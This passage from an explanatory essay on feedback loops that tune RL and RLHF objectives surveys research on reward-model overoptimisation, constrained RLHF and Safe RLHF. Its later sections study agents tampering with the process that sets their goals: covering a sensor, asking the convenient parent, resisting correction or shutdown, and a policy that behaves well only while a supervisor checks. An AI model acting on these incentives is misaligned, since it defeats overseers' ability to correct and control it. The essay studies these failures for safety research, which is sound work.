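so the error shrinks at every step as long as C K_P is below 1. If something also pushes entropy by a constant amount D at each step, proportional control settles at an error of D/(C K_P). The integral term removes this remaining error, provided the gains are small enough for the loop to be stable. For example, let D be −0.002 and C be 0.05. Proportional control alone would leave entropy at 0.06 instead of 0.1. With the integral term, the error disappears and the accumulated sum supplies the α of −0.04 that cancels the push.

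Yang and colleagues use the version without D for on-policy training, where every update uses replies the current model has just written, and conclude that the proportional term is then enough. But their proof assumes that ordinary training leaves entropy unchanged once it reaches its target, while in their own tests entropy kept falling during ordinary on-policy training. The version with D seems to fit both cases better. Even then, C depends on the policy, so the proof covers small movements around a steady state, not a whole training run.

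The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Each step used 512 problems with eight replies to each, and 2,000 steps took about 20,000 GPU-hours. With plain GRPO, entropy dropped sharply after about 1,000 steps and performance later declined. With EntroPIC, entropy stayed near its target of 0.1.

The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. In the last column, a problem counts as solved if any of several attempts is correct. In off-policy training, the program makes four updates from each batch, so the later updates use replies from a slightly older version of the model.

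| Method | Average accuracy | Solved in at least one attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 45.5% | 68.3% |
| On-policy, GRPO | 55.2% | 73.2% |
| On-policy, AEC (another entropy controller) | 56.9% | 75.2% |
| On-policy, EntroPIC | 58.7% | 77.0% |
| Off-policy, GRPO | 49.3% | 69.4% |
| Off-policy, proportional term only | 52.2% | 72.2% |
| Off-policy, both terms | 54.7% | 73.2% |

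The off-policy results support using the integral term, since the proportional term alone failed to hold entropy at its target. EntroPIC's lead over AEC is less certain, partly because the tables give no spread between training runs. In a separate test of targets, EntroPIC with the same target of 0.1 scored 57.4% and 72.5% after 2,000 steps, so much of that lead could come from which saved version of the model the researchers evaluated.

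When Yang and colleagues raised the target from 0.1 to 0.3, average accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.0%, but the share of problems solved at least once rose from 72.5% to 75.5%. A lower target therefore suits developers who want one reliable answer more than those who will sample many answers and check them. The researchers set the target at 0.4 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering. That model averaged 65.4% on nine sets of problems, compared with 63.7% and 62.1% for two other models trained from the same starting point. The three also differed in other parts of their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the controller.

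The published code limits α to between −1 and 1 but does not limit the accumulated error, so windup could occur if entropy stayed off target for a very long time. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to set the target and that the method may help little where on-policy training already keeps entropy stable.

### The score beyond which true quality falls

Quality is harder to measure than entropy, which is easy to measure exactly. A reward model only approximates people's preferences, and a language model trained hard against it will learn to produce replies that the reward model scores too highly, such as wordy answers or invented details that suggest expertise.

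Having people check a language model's outputs throughout training is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) therefore uses a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. This model labels the data for a second reward model, the proxy, and the language model trains against the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy because people's preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. In such experiments, the gold score typically rises with the proxy score at first, then often falls. Gao and colleagues found that a larger proxy and more training data reduce this problem.

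In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) define the proxy point as the score at which true quality peaks. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the line matched the wording of the real one, and another whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human judgment, they used an average of other automatic measures of quality and diversity.

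To find the proxy points, the researchers trained models on each of the two rewards separately, with no KL penalty, and plotted the evaluation score against the reward. In both cases, the evaluation score rose and then fell as the reward increased. They then fitted a surface to the results from both sets of runs and took its highest point. The reward values at that point differed from those at the two separate peaks because the rewards are correlated, so raising one also changes the other.

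This complicates the simplest remedy, which is to stop training when quality starts to fall. With several rewards, one may pass its proxy point while another is still well short. Moskovitz and colleagues instead turn the proxy points into constraints and use Lagrange multipliers to set the weights. In one version the model stays as close as possible to its starting point while each reward equals its target. With a single reward, the advantage that drives learning is

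A = (1 − μ) A_KL + μ A_reward

Here A_KL is the advantage for staying close to the starting model, and A_reward is the advantage for the reward model's score. The multiplier μ rises while the score is below its target and falls while it is above. At μ = 1 the model learns only to raise its score, and at μ = 0 it learns only to return towards its starting point. At μ = −1 the formula becomes 2A_KL − A_reward, so training lowers the score. A one-sided constraint, which removes the reward's weight once the score reaches its target, would be simpler, but the score could then drift past the target as the model improved on a correlated reward.

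With one reward model and perfect optimisation, this method produces no better policies than a fixed KL penalty can. The policy closest to the starting model with a given average score is also the best policy under a KL penalty of some strength β. The feedback loop finds β automatically, but a developer who already knew the right value could fix it and avoid the risk of oscillation. The loop is more useful with several rewards, where it has to find several weights that affect one another.

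Finding the proxy points takes many training runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues also propose a version that needs only one. It measures true quality from time to time during the run and uses a search method to choose the next targets. An inner loop adjusts the weights to meet the targets, while an outer loop moves the targets. They report that their constrained methods improved evaluation scores, but they tested only one small model on one task, with automatic scoring in place of human judgments.

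A developer can also set targets without looking for proxy points, as *JudgePanel* does for the separate rewards of its answer-grading model.

### Changes to the multiplier rule

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, rebuilt the constrained method for a larger model, Alpaca-7B. The original method limits the multiplier μ by passing it through tanh, a smooth function whose output lies between −1 and 1. In the new version, training had few steps with large batches, so the multiplier stayed high for too long after the score had reached its target. They replaced tanh with a cut-off at −1 and 1.

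This is another case of windup. For example, a long shortfall might push the number inside tanh up to 3, giving a multiplier of 0.995. If the score then rises above its target and each update subtracts 0.1 from that number, the multiplier is still 0.96 after ten updates. A stored multiplier capped at 1 would have fallen to zero over the same ten updates.

Dai, Chen and colleagues report that the constrained method remained unstable after the change and that the length of its replies varied unpredictably. They attribute the instability to Lagrangian methods in general. Moskovitz and colleagues cite guarantees that the average of the policies and multipliers over training approaches a solution, under assumptions that large neural networks don't meet. Even if the average settles, the individual policies can keep oscillating around it, and a developer releases one of these policies rather than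 the average.

Optimistic updates, an idea from the study of two-player games, address these swings. Instead of the present error e, the update uses 2eₖ − eₖ₋₁, which extrapolates the latest change one step ahead. Adding up these updates with a step size of η gives

μₖ = η (e₁ + … + eₖ) + η eₖ

when the multiplier and the error before the first update are both zero. This is proportional-integral control with equal gains. The proportional term damps the swings for the same reason as in Safety Gym, and a developer who already has a PI controller can get the same effect by choosing its gains.

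### Separate models for help and harm

A single reward model has to combine qualities that may conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful. An annotator who must pick the better reply has to settle this trade-off alone, and the reward model learns a mixture of many annotators' choices. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by asking for separate judgments. Annotators label each reply safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then rank pairs of replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

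The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model. Rankings alone would leave the cost model's zero arbitrary, as it is in any reward model. With the safety labels, training also pushes costs above zero for replies labelled harmful and below zero for those labelled safe, so zero marks the boundary between them. A limit on cost therefore has a meaning before reinforcement learning starts, while a proxy point has to be found by experiment.

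Ideally, no reply would have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every reply, so Safe RLHF limits the average instead:

maximise E[R(y)] subject to E[C(y)] + d ≤ 0

Here R(y) and C(y) are the reward and cost of reply y, and the developer chooses d. A Lagrange multiplier sets the penalty for cost and falls when the model is safer than the limit requires, which reduces the incentive to refuse everything.

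Training mixes ordinary prompts with dangerous ones, so very safe answers to ordinary prompts can offset harmful answers to others. Raising d makes the limit stricter but does not prevent this.

Dai, Pan and colleagues repeated the process three times, starting from Alpaca-7B. From the second round on, they attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful replies, and added those prompts to the data. People then judged new replies, and the researchers retrained both scoring models. In human evaluations, the final model was significantly more helpful and less harmful than the original.

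### What remains after training

All these loops stop when training ends. The released model contains no KL coefficient, α or multiplier, so no penalty increases if users start asking more dangerous questions.

Even if the multiplier takes many values during training, the model doesn't learn to respond to a new one, because its input doesn't include the current value. It learns a single compromise that suits the objective weights used near the end of training. Changing the balance later requires further training, unless the developer planned for it, for example by making the weights an input.

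The repeated rounds of Safe RLHF come closer to adjusting a model's goals, because people see how the current version fails and change what the next one learns. But each adjustment takes a new round of labelling and training, whereas the loop in Millidge's proposal would change what a trained agent pursues from one moment to the next. The language-model work shows that feedback can keep measured quantities near their targets while a large network learns, but it doesn't test Millidge's proposal.

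### A steady score with falling quality

Dai, Chen and colleagues tested whether holding a score at its proxy point, where true quality had peaked, protects true quality. They used a gold model based on Llama3-8B and proxies with between 774 million and 2.7 billion parameters. In several unconstrained training runs, they recorded the proxy score at which the gold score began to fall, then chose the most cautious of these values as the target. The constrained method kept the proxy score near the target, but the gold score continued to change. They conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to show when over-optimisation begins.

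For example, a model might write three kinds of reply. Plain replies have a proxy score and a true quality of 0, and good replies have a score and a quality of 1. Padded replies have a proxy score of 2 because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, but their true quality is 0.

| Policy | Plain | Good | Padded | Proxy score | True quality | KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
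| Starting model | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Best policy under a KL penalty | 11% | 78% | 11% | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Same penalty, about half as strong | 1% | 47% | 52% | 1.51 | 0.47 | 2.01 |
| Plain and padded only | 50% | 0% | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.96 |

As the KL penalty weakens, true quality peaks at a proxy score of exactly 1.00, which is therefore the proxy point. The last policy has the same score but gives no good replies. A loop that tracks only the score measures no error for either policy. A lower target doesn't help, because a mixture of 60% plain and 40% padded replies scores 0.8 and is just as worthless.

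The second policy in the table does better than the last one on the objective of staying close to the starting model, and perfect optimisation would find it. Real training may move between policies with the same score, particularly while the multiplier is oscillating. The researchers also located the target in runs without a KL penalty and then used it in runs that stayed close to the starting model, where quality may peak at a different score.

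Measuring a second quantity helps, since a KL of 1.96 would have exposed the last policy. But KL distance is only a rough guide to where the reward model can be trusted. Dai, Chen and colleagues found a more direct guide by also training the reward model to predict the next token in its own training data. In one run, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when a reply contained only tokens that were possible according to these predictions, and on 58.1% when it contained others, compared with 50% for guessing. Replies containing other tokens became more common as ordinary training went on.

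Their own method therefore assigns a very low value to any token that the reward model's training data makes extremely unlikely, and leaves the other values unchanged. With this method, proxy and gold scores both kept rising. In a further test, with GPT-4o judging in place of humans, the model from ordinary training won only 46.8% of comparisons with its starting point after 158 steps, although its proxy score had risen. The new method's model won 61.5%. This test did not include the constrained method. The new method also can't correct a reward model that misjudges familiar text.

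An automatic checker avoids some of these errors, but its score is also a proxy. Yang and colleagues present one of their trained model's answers as an example of exploratory reasoning. The problem asks for the sum of the three positive values of k for which the function (x − 18)(x − 72)(x − 98)(x − k)/x has a minimum at exactly two points. The model's total, 240, is correct for positive x, but it adds 46, 72 and 122, while the correct values are 8, 32 and 200. The answer also omits the analysis as too complex to show. A checker that compares only final answers would give it full marks.

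*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing the finished model with fresh human judgments, hostile prompts and safety tests. Those judgments are most informative if the training loop doesn't use them. Moskovitz and colleagues let a search method adjust the targets to raise an evaluation score, which makes the evaluation part of what training optimises. Measuring the score a few times per run puts little optimisation pressure on it, but a developer who used it at every step would need an independent way to check whether the replies were still improving.

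## When the agent can influence the loop that sets its objective

An outer loop measures the agent's behaviour, so the agent's actions can influence the measurements. Suppose a supervisor raises the warehouse robot's penalty whenever a camera shows the robot with a dead battery. The robot can keep the penalty low by recharging in time, or by letting its battery die where the camera can't see it. If the loop relies on a person's judgment, the robot may be able to change what that person sees or believes.

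An agent that can influence the loop learns to do so only if the rewards it learns from, or plans for, extend past the change of objective. In the training method of Stooke and colleagues, the penalty weight changes only between policy updates. An action may lower the weight in later episodes, but the update credits the action only with what happened in its own episode. An incentive to lower the weight appears if the weight changes within an episode, or if the agent plans across many changes.

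### A sensor worth covering

Suppose a sensor in the loading bay sets the robot's goal each morning. If the bay is clear, the goal is to deliver parcels, which can earn 10 points that day. If it is congested, the goal is to count stock, which can earn 2. Both readings are equally likely, so a robot that leaves the sensor alone averages 6 points a day. If the robot covered the sensor so that it always read "clear", it would lose 1 point to the time this took, but it would deliver parcels every day and earn 9.

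Covering the sensor gives the robot a net gain as long as doing so loses it fewer than 4 points. The robot can learn by trial and error that it gets more points on days when the sensor is covered, without understanding what the sensor is for.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot with the same problem. At the door of a concert, it gives wristbands to people who are old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it earns a point for serving somebody with a wristband and loses one for serving somebody without. Humans check the ID of one attendee in a hundred and penalise the robot if it made a mistake. In the model, half the attendees are old enough, and their looks indicate this correctly two times out of three. Giving a wristband to somebody who looks too young is still worth about 0.99 points, because the later sale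 is almost certain and the penalty is rare, so the robot gives everybody a wristband.

One way to remove this incentive is to have the agent judge every plan by its present reward function, including plans to change that function. It then gains nothing by switching to an easier reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

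Such an agent also has a reason to resist correction. If the warehouse robot's present goal is to deliver parcels, a day of counting stock is worth nothing to it. Leaving the sensor alone is worth 5 and covering it is worth 9. Raising the reward for counting stock to 100 wouldn't help, because the robot would still judge that day by parcels. In an example from Everitt and Hutter, an agent that gathers rocks avoids the user, who might change its reward function, and keeps gathering rocks.

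### Riggable and influenceable processes

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, set out formally what makes a way of choosing an agent's objective open to manipulation. They describe it as a rule that gives the probability P(R | h) of each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The average reward function after that history is

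e(h) = Σ P(R | h) R

summed over the possible reward functions. The process is unriggable if, from any point in a run, the expected value of e(h) at the end is the same for every policy. If the agent can shift this expectation, the process is riggable. The loading-bay sensor is riggable, because the average goal is half parcels and half stock if the robot leaves it alone, and all parcels if the robot covers it.

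A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward depends only on the environment μ, and the agent's experience merely helps it to work out which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Here the sum runs over the possible environments.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who will become a banker or a doctor, whichever the first parent they ask recommends. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. If the parents always agree but the child doesn't know on which career, asking either of them reveals a fact that was already settled, so the process is uninfluenceable.

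Now suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. Each career then has a 50% chance whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the child's career still depends on which parent the child asks, so the process is influenceable.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards, so that it earns a point if its opponent wins. The chance of a reward for a white win is one half whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. The agent still gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

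Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, defined over a large enough set of environments, with the same average reward function after every history. An agent that maximises expected reward behaves identically under both. But the counterpart may use reward functions nobody would choose. In the example of the independent parents, it gives a child whose parents both say "banker" one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

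Riggable processes can also lead an agent to choose a plan that is worse than another under every goal it might have. Suppose one robot covers the sensor and delivers parcels, while another delivers parcels without touching the sensor. The first scores 9 if the goal is parcels and −1 if the goal is stock, while the second scores 10 and 0. Covering the sensor is worse under either goal, yet it is the best plan under the riggable process because it earns 9, while delivering parcels regardless of an honest reading earns only 5 on average.

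Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. They also prove that the reward functions in any riggable process can be replaced, with the rest of the process unchanged, so that the best policy makes one. This doesn't imply that every riggable process causes a sacrifice with the rewards it already has.

### Asking the convenient parent

To see whether ordinary learning would find these strategies, Armstrong and colleagues modeled the career choice in a small grid. The agent starts between a pile of money, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. The father stands one square away and the mother two squares away on the other side. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, each career's reward counts for half.

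The researchers used Q-learning, an algorithm that learns a value for each action in each state, and ran it 1,000 times for each set-up. They compared the ordinary agent with one whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked, which they took to be the correct goal.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Its own score | Its score under the correct goal | Score of the other agent |
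| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, because banking counts in full only after it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids asking a question whose answer would lower its score. An outer loop that relies on people's feedback could have the same problem if the agent can choose when to ask for feedback.

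Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious objection to Millidge's proposal, whose main attraction is run-time modification. But a riggable process only gives the agent an opportunity to tamper. Whether the agent does so depends on what it would lose by tampering and on whether the benefit affects what it learns.

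### Paying for the change, or ignoring it

A designer can make the robot indifferent to a change of goal by giving it extra points equal to those it would lose. If the sensor selects stock, the robot gets 8 extra points, so its total is 10 under either reading. Covering the sensor would then lose it a point and gain it nothing.

If forcing either reading loses the robot one point, the payment can be anywhere from 6 to 10 without giving the robot a reason to tamper. Below 6, the robot does better by forcing a "clear" reading, and above 10, it does better by forcing a "congested" one. If tampering loses no points, only a payment of exactly 8 removes the incentive to tamper, and the designer has to know how much reward the robot could get under each goal.

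*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines such compensation for an AI system with a shutdown button. In one version, the system receives on shutdown whatever reward it would expect from the moment it reaches the button. This doesn't necessarily stop it from taking a route around the button or turning itself into a system without one. In the paper's example, a slight penalty for avoiding the button is enough to make the system accept shutdown, but the paper calls the arrangement brittle. The compensation also gives the system no reason to put a shutdown button in other agents it builds. Similarly, if a box fell and covered the warehouse robot's sensor, the robot would have no reason to move the box.

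A counterfactual goal avoids this problem. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions to maximise a reward that somebody writes down and puts in an envelope. If somebody will write the reward in an hour, the agent can write its own instead. It can't influence a reward that somebody wrote an hour ago, or the counterfactual one, which somebody would have written if nobody had turned the agent on.

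For the warehouse robot, the goal would be whatever the sensor would have selected if the robot had stayed in its dock. Covering the sensor doesn't change that goal, but the robot then has to guess it. Its best option is to deliver parcels, which is the right goal half the time, for an average reward of 4 after the penalty for covering the sensor. The robot would also give up a limited amount of reward to uncover a blocked sensor.

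Another option is for the robot to judge plans by its present goal and assume that this goal will never change. The robot then has no reason to prevent the change because it doesn't expect it, not because it accepts the new goal.

| How the robot scores its plans | Leaves the sensor alone | Covers the sensor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By the goal the sensor selects | 6 | 9 |
| By parcels, expecting that the goal may change | 5 | 9 |
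| By parcels, assuming that the goal won't change | 10 | 9 |
| By the selected goal, plus 8 points for stock | 10 | 9 |
| By the goal an untouched sensor would have selected | 6 | 4 |

An agent that ignores a coming change also does not prepare for it. The robot might load a day's worth of parcels just before the sensor assigns it to stock.

The counterfactual goal discourages the robot from covering the sensor most strongly, by 2 points compared with 1 point for the two other methods that discourage it. But it needs a reliable model of what would have happened without the agent's influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that it also doesn't give people live control, because the agent follows the instruction they would have given rather than the one they give. To restore live control at the concert, they let a drink affect the robot's reward only if a human has checked the customer's ID.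 The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. But humans check few customers, so a robot that had to learn by trial and error would get useful feedback on only a small fraction of its sales.

### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

An outer loop can also override the agent's actions without changing its reward, for example by stopping the agent when it is very uncertain. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. These interruptions reduce the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay in, although its designers wanted it to go out.

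Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without further interruptions, however often people interrupt it. They treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's policy, not as an event in the world. Whether the agent learns to avoid interruptions then depends on its update rule.

Q-learning moves its estimate for an action towards

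r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of action a′ in the next state, and the maximum is over all possible next actions. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action that the agent actually takes next. When the robot is outside, carrying a box has a value of 1 and standing still has a value of 0. Q-learning always uses the 1, even if somebody has just forced the robot to stop. Sarsa uses 1 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, which average 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong make Sarsa safely interruptible by having it draw the next action for the update from the agent's own policy, not from the interruption.

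Orseau and Armstrong's proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so the probability of interruption can approach certainty only gradually. It also assumes a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. They extended the result to an idealised agent that nobody could build, but left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy could easily be made safely interruptible.

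*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, attributes the difference in how algorithms respond to interruptions to whether they learn about the policy they are following. Sarsa and policy gradients do, and the paper classes both as not safely interruptible without modification. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this explanation is wrong, because the modified Sarsa also learns about its own policy but ignores interruptions. An algorithm's response depends on the equation it ends up solving. A method that simply searches for the policy with the highest observed reward takes interruptions into account in every way it can.

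Langlois and Everitt tested this with an agent that chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Doing the task properly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor stops the real run and the agent loses 3 points. The environment gives the agent the task it didn't choose one time in ten.

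| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning and modified Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Does the task properly | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Does the task properly | Does the task properly | 1.8 |

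The averages follow from the rewards and the one-in-ten rule. The evolution strategy, which tries variations of a policy and favours those that get more reward, learned a policy that behaves well only when the supervisor is checking. Each algorithm's learned policy was the same in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt write that the agents with the lowest reward are arguably preferable, because the supervisor keeps catching them and can see that the reward is faulty.

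An agent that ignores interruptions may also ignore harmful changes to its own behavior. In one test the agent could pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The algorithms that left their off switch alone drank the whisky, while the others avoided it but disabled the switch. A designer can sometimes avoid both problems by recording the random moves as events in the world and the interruptions as changes to the agent's actions. But an agent can't tell by itself which changes its designer wants it to ignore.

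Safe interruptibility also does not protect the process that sets the agent's goal. The agents that asked the convenient parent used Q-learning, which is safely interruptible. Q-learning does not account for someone overriding the agent's next action, but the agent still learns where each action leads, including which actions lead to an easier goal.

### An outer loop that reveals a hidden incentive

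Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that an outer loop can undo the protection a designer might hope to get against these problems by training a short-sighted agent that counts only its immediate reward. They call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve the agent's performance but the agent wouldn't learn it even with unlimited training. Changing the learning algorithm can reveal the incentive even if the reward stays the same.

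In the main test, an agent chooses at each step whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that never does averages −0.5. Even so, an agent that counts only the present reward should never cooperate. A simple policy-gradient learner with a discount factor of zero almost never cooperated.

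Krueger and colleagues then tuned the learning rate with population-based training, which replaced the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth at regular intervals. Learners that happened to cooperate had earned more, so the outer loop copied them, and large populations often ended up cooperating. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals.

Cooperation emerged partly because the outer loop evaluates learners over a longer period than they use to evaluate their own actions. When the researchers replaced the outer loop with a policy-gradient method, cooperation appeared again if the method added up rewards over several steps, but not if it used rewards from a single step. But population-based training produced cooperation even when it acted after every step, which a longer period can't explain. A learner that cooperates now has probably just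 cooperated, so it is already benefiting from that earlier cooperation when the outer loop scores it.

This correlation can mislead an agent even when there is no outer loop. In three of five runs, a short-sighted Q-learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. In its experience, cooperation mostly followed cooperation (reward 0) and refusal mostly followed refusal (reward −0.5), so it did not learn a higher value for refusing.

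As a remedy, the researchers moved the learners between copies of the environment after every step, so that one learner's cooperation benefited another. This reduced cooperation nearly to its level without an outer loop, but it still reached 20% at times with ten learners and an interval of one step.

The remedy failed in a simulated news service, where seeing an article makes readers more interested in its topic, and articles they dislike drive them away. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. Within a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Krueger and colleagues built these effects into the simulation, so it shows only that an outer loop can strengthen them. Recommenders with the outer loop caused more change than equally accurate ones without it only when accuracy was above 60%,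 which suggests that weaker learners couldn't exploit the effect.

The danger is greatest for outer loops that search, because a loop that tries several reward weights and keeps whichever gives the best measured result may favour agents that influence the measurement. A PID rule doesn't choose between agents by their results, so it doesn't favour such agents in this way. It can still respond to a false measurement, though, and an agent that learns over long enough periods can discover how to produce one.

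### Whether appetite shows that agents accept new goals

Millidge's evidence that a loop can change an agent's goals without the agent opposing the change comes mostly from appetite, which people seldom resist directly. In the discussion of his proposal, he also says that humans are exceptionally well aligned with their basic bodily needs. He suggests that they are less reliably moral because the hypothalamus has no comparable built-in drive for morality.

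He also lists exceptions, including bulimia, the perhaps apocryphal story that Romans vomited at banquets to make room for more food, and severe depression, which seems to stop mood from returning to normal. Bulimia is the closest parallel to covering the sensor, because the person gives the loop the signals of a meal while keeping most of the calories out of the body.

Such cases are exceptions, and Millidge is right that appetite usually works. But appetite is an easy case because eating satisfies the old goal before others take over, so a hungry person has no reason to prevent fullness. The loading-bay sensor, by contrast, takes the robot off parcels while there are still parcels to deliver, and a designer who corrects a faulty reward does so while the agent could still earn more from it. A better comparison would be telling people that a doctor will remove their interest in their work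 tomorrow, which few would readily agree to. Appetite is therefore better evidence that goals can change without retraining than that an agent will let somebody else change them.

Millidge says it is unclear whether this acceptance would survive in an agent that could reflect on its drives and modify itself. The commenter who doubted that flexible goals help with an autonomous agent is more pessimistic. He considers humans barely aligned on average and thinks that even a slightly inaccurate copy of human drives could be deadly.

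An engineer can make self-modification harder by running the outer loop on a separate machine. This protects the code that sets the weights, but the agent could still manipulate the measurements that code receives, much as people with bulimia circumvent appetite regulation without altering the hypothalamus.

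## Testing whether bounded goals prevent over-optimisation

The safety case for homeostatic goals rests mainly on the idea that an agent that seeks only a limited amount of something should gain little from tampering with its feedback loop or taking other extreme measures.

Suppose an agent has a target of 100 paperclips in a bin and loses points equal to the square of the distance from the target. Each clip it adds on the way to 100 is worth less than the one before. The agent also stocks coffee, under the same penalty, and is five packets short of its target, so the next packet is worth 9 points. Once the bin holds 96 clips, the next clip is worth 7, so adding coffee is a better use of the agent's time. When both are at their targets, a factory that could make a million clips is worth nothing to the agent. An agent that earned a point for every clip would gain from the factory, and from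 the money and influence to build another.

In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher who has written about such goals since 2017, proposes a reward of this kind:

reward = −Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − tᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the present level of quantity i, tᵢ its target and wᵢ its weight. Unlike drive reduction, this formula penalises the distance itself at every step. An agent loses as much by overshooting as by falling short, which Pihlakas considers stricter than optimising less hard. Squaring also discourages the agent from sacrificing one goal to perfect the rest, because it loses 100 points by missing one target by 10, but only 10 points by missing ten targets by 1. He says he has used similar goals in workforce-planning software for 15 years, though a program that schedules staff has few chances to gain power.

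Pihlakas expects an agent that has met all its targets to stay idle, and to accept new targets more readily than a maximiser would. The agent is designed to assume that its targets may change, so it has less reason to plan far ahead, and once at rest it has no strong incentive to block new tasks. But if it judges the future by its present target of 100, it will lose 1 point a step if the target changes to 101, and 10,000 points a step if it changes to 200. It would therefore hardly resist a small correction but would strongly resist a large one, which is the kind that a serious mistake calls for. The agent's willingness to accept new targets thus depends mostly on the assumption that targets may change, which a designer could try to build into an agent with any kind of goal. Pihlakas lists as unsolved the problem of keeping an agent from resisting, reversing or inducing such changes.

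### Making sure of enough

The target in these examples is bounded, but the penalty for missing it has no limit, so the agent can put more effort into security than a maximiser would. Suppose the bin holds 100 clips and there is a 1% chance each day that a thief empties it. If the agent loses 10,000 points when the bin is empty, the risk of theft loses it 100 points a day on average. A lock that halves the risk reduces this loss by 50 points, a second lock reduces it by another 25, and so on. If installing each lock deducts 1 point, an agent that plans for one day installs six, and one that plans for a thousand days installs sixteen. An agent that earns one point per clip loses only 1 point a day to the thief on average, so if it plans for one day it installs no locks, though it keeps making clips.

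A commenter on Pihlakas's post raises the same problem, describing an agent that might build an impenetrable fortress around the bin for a tiny gain in certainty. Pihlakas replies that walls have diminishing returns too, so at some point the agent should turn to its other goals. The lock example supports this, since each lock is worth half as much as the last. But when the agent stops depends on the resources each lock takes, and a very capable agent might need almost none.

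His other reply is better. A request for 100 clips doesn't usually mean 100 clips must stay in the bin, because somebody will take them away. A goal of delivering 100 clips once ends with the delivery, although the agent may still act to make sure the delivery happened. A designer could also cap the penalty. If the agent lost at most 50 points for an empty bin, even the first lock would not save enough points in a day to make up for those lost by adding it. But the agent would then treat an empty bin as barely worse than one seven clips short.

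Pihlakas would bound safety checks too, because an agent with too strong a safety rule might use all its resources checking that it was safe. He accepts that some goals, such as accumulating money or guarding against future risks, have no natural target, and suggests giving these diminishing returns. This slows the agent down but doesn't give it a point at which to stop. For example, if its reward is the natural logarithm of its money, every doubling adds about 0.69 points, however rich it already is.

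A target that the agent can never reach causes a similar problem, because it is always the furthest from being met and takes all the agent's effort. Pihlakas says that the agent must then give up some goals, but leaves open how it should choose which ones.

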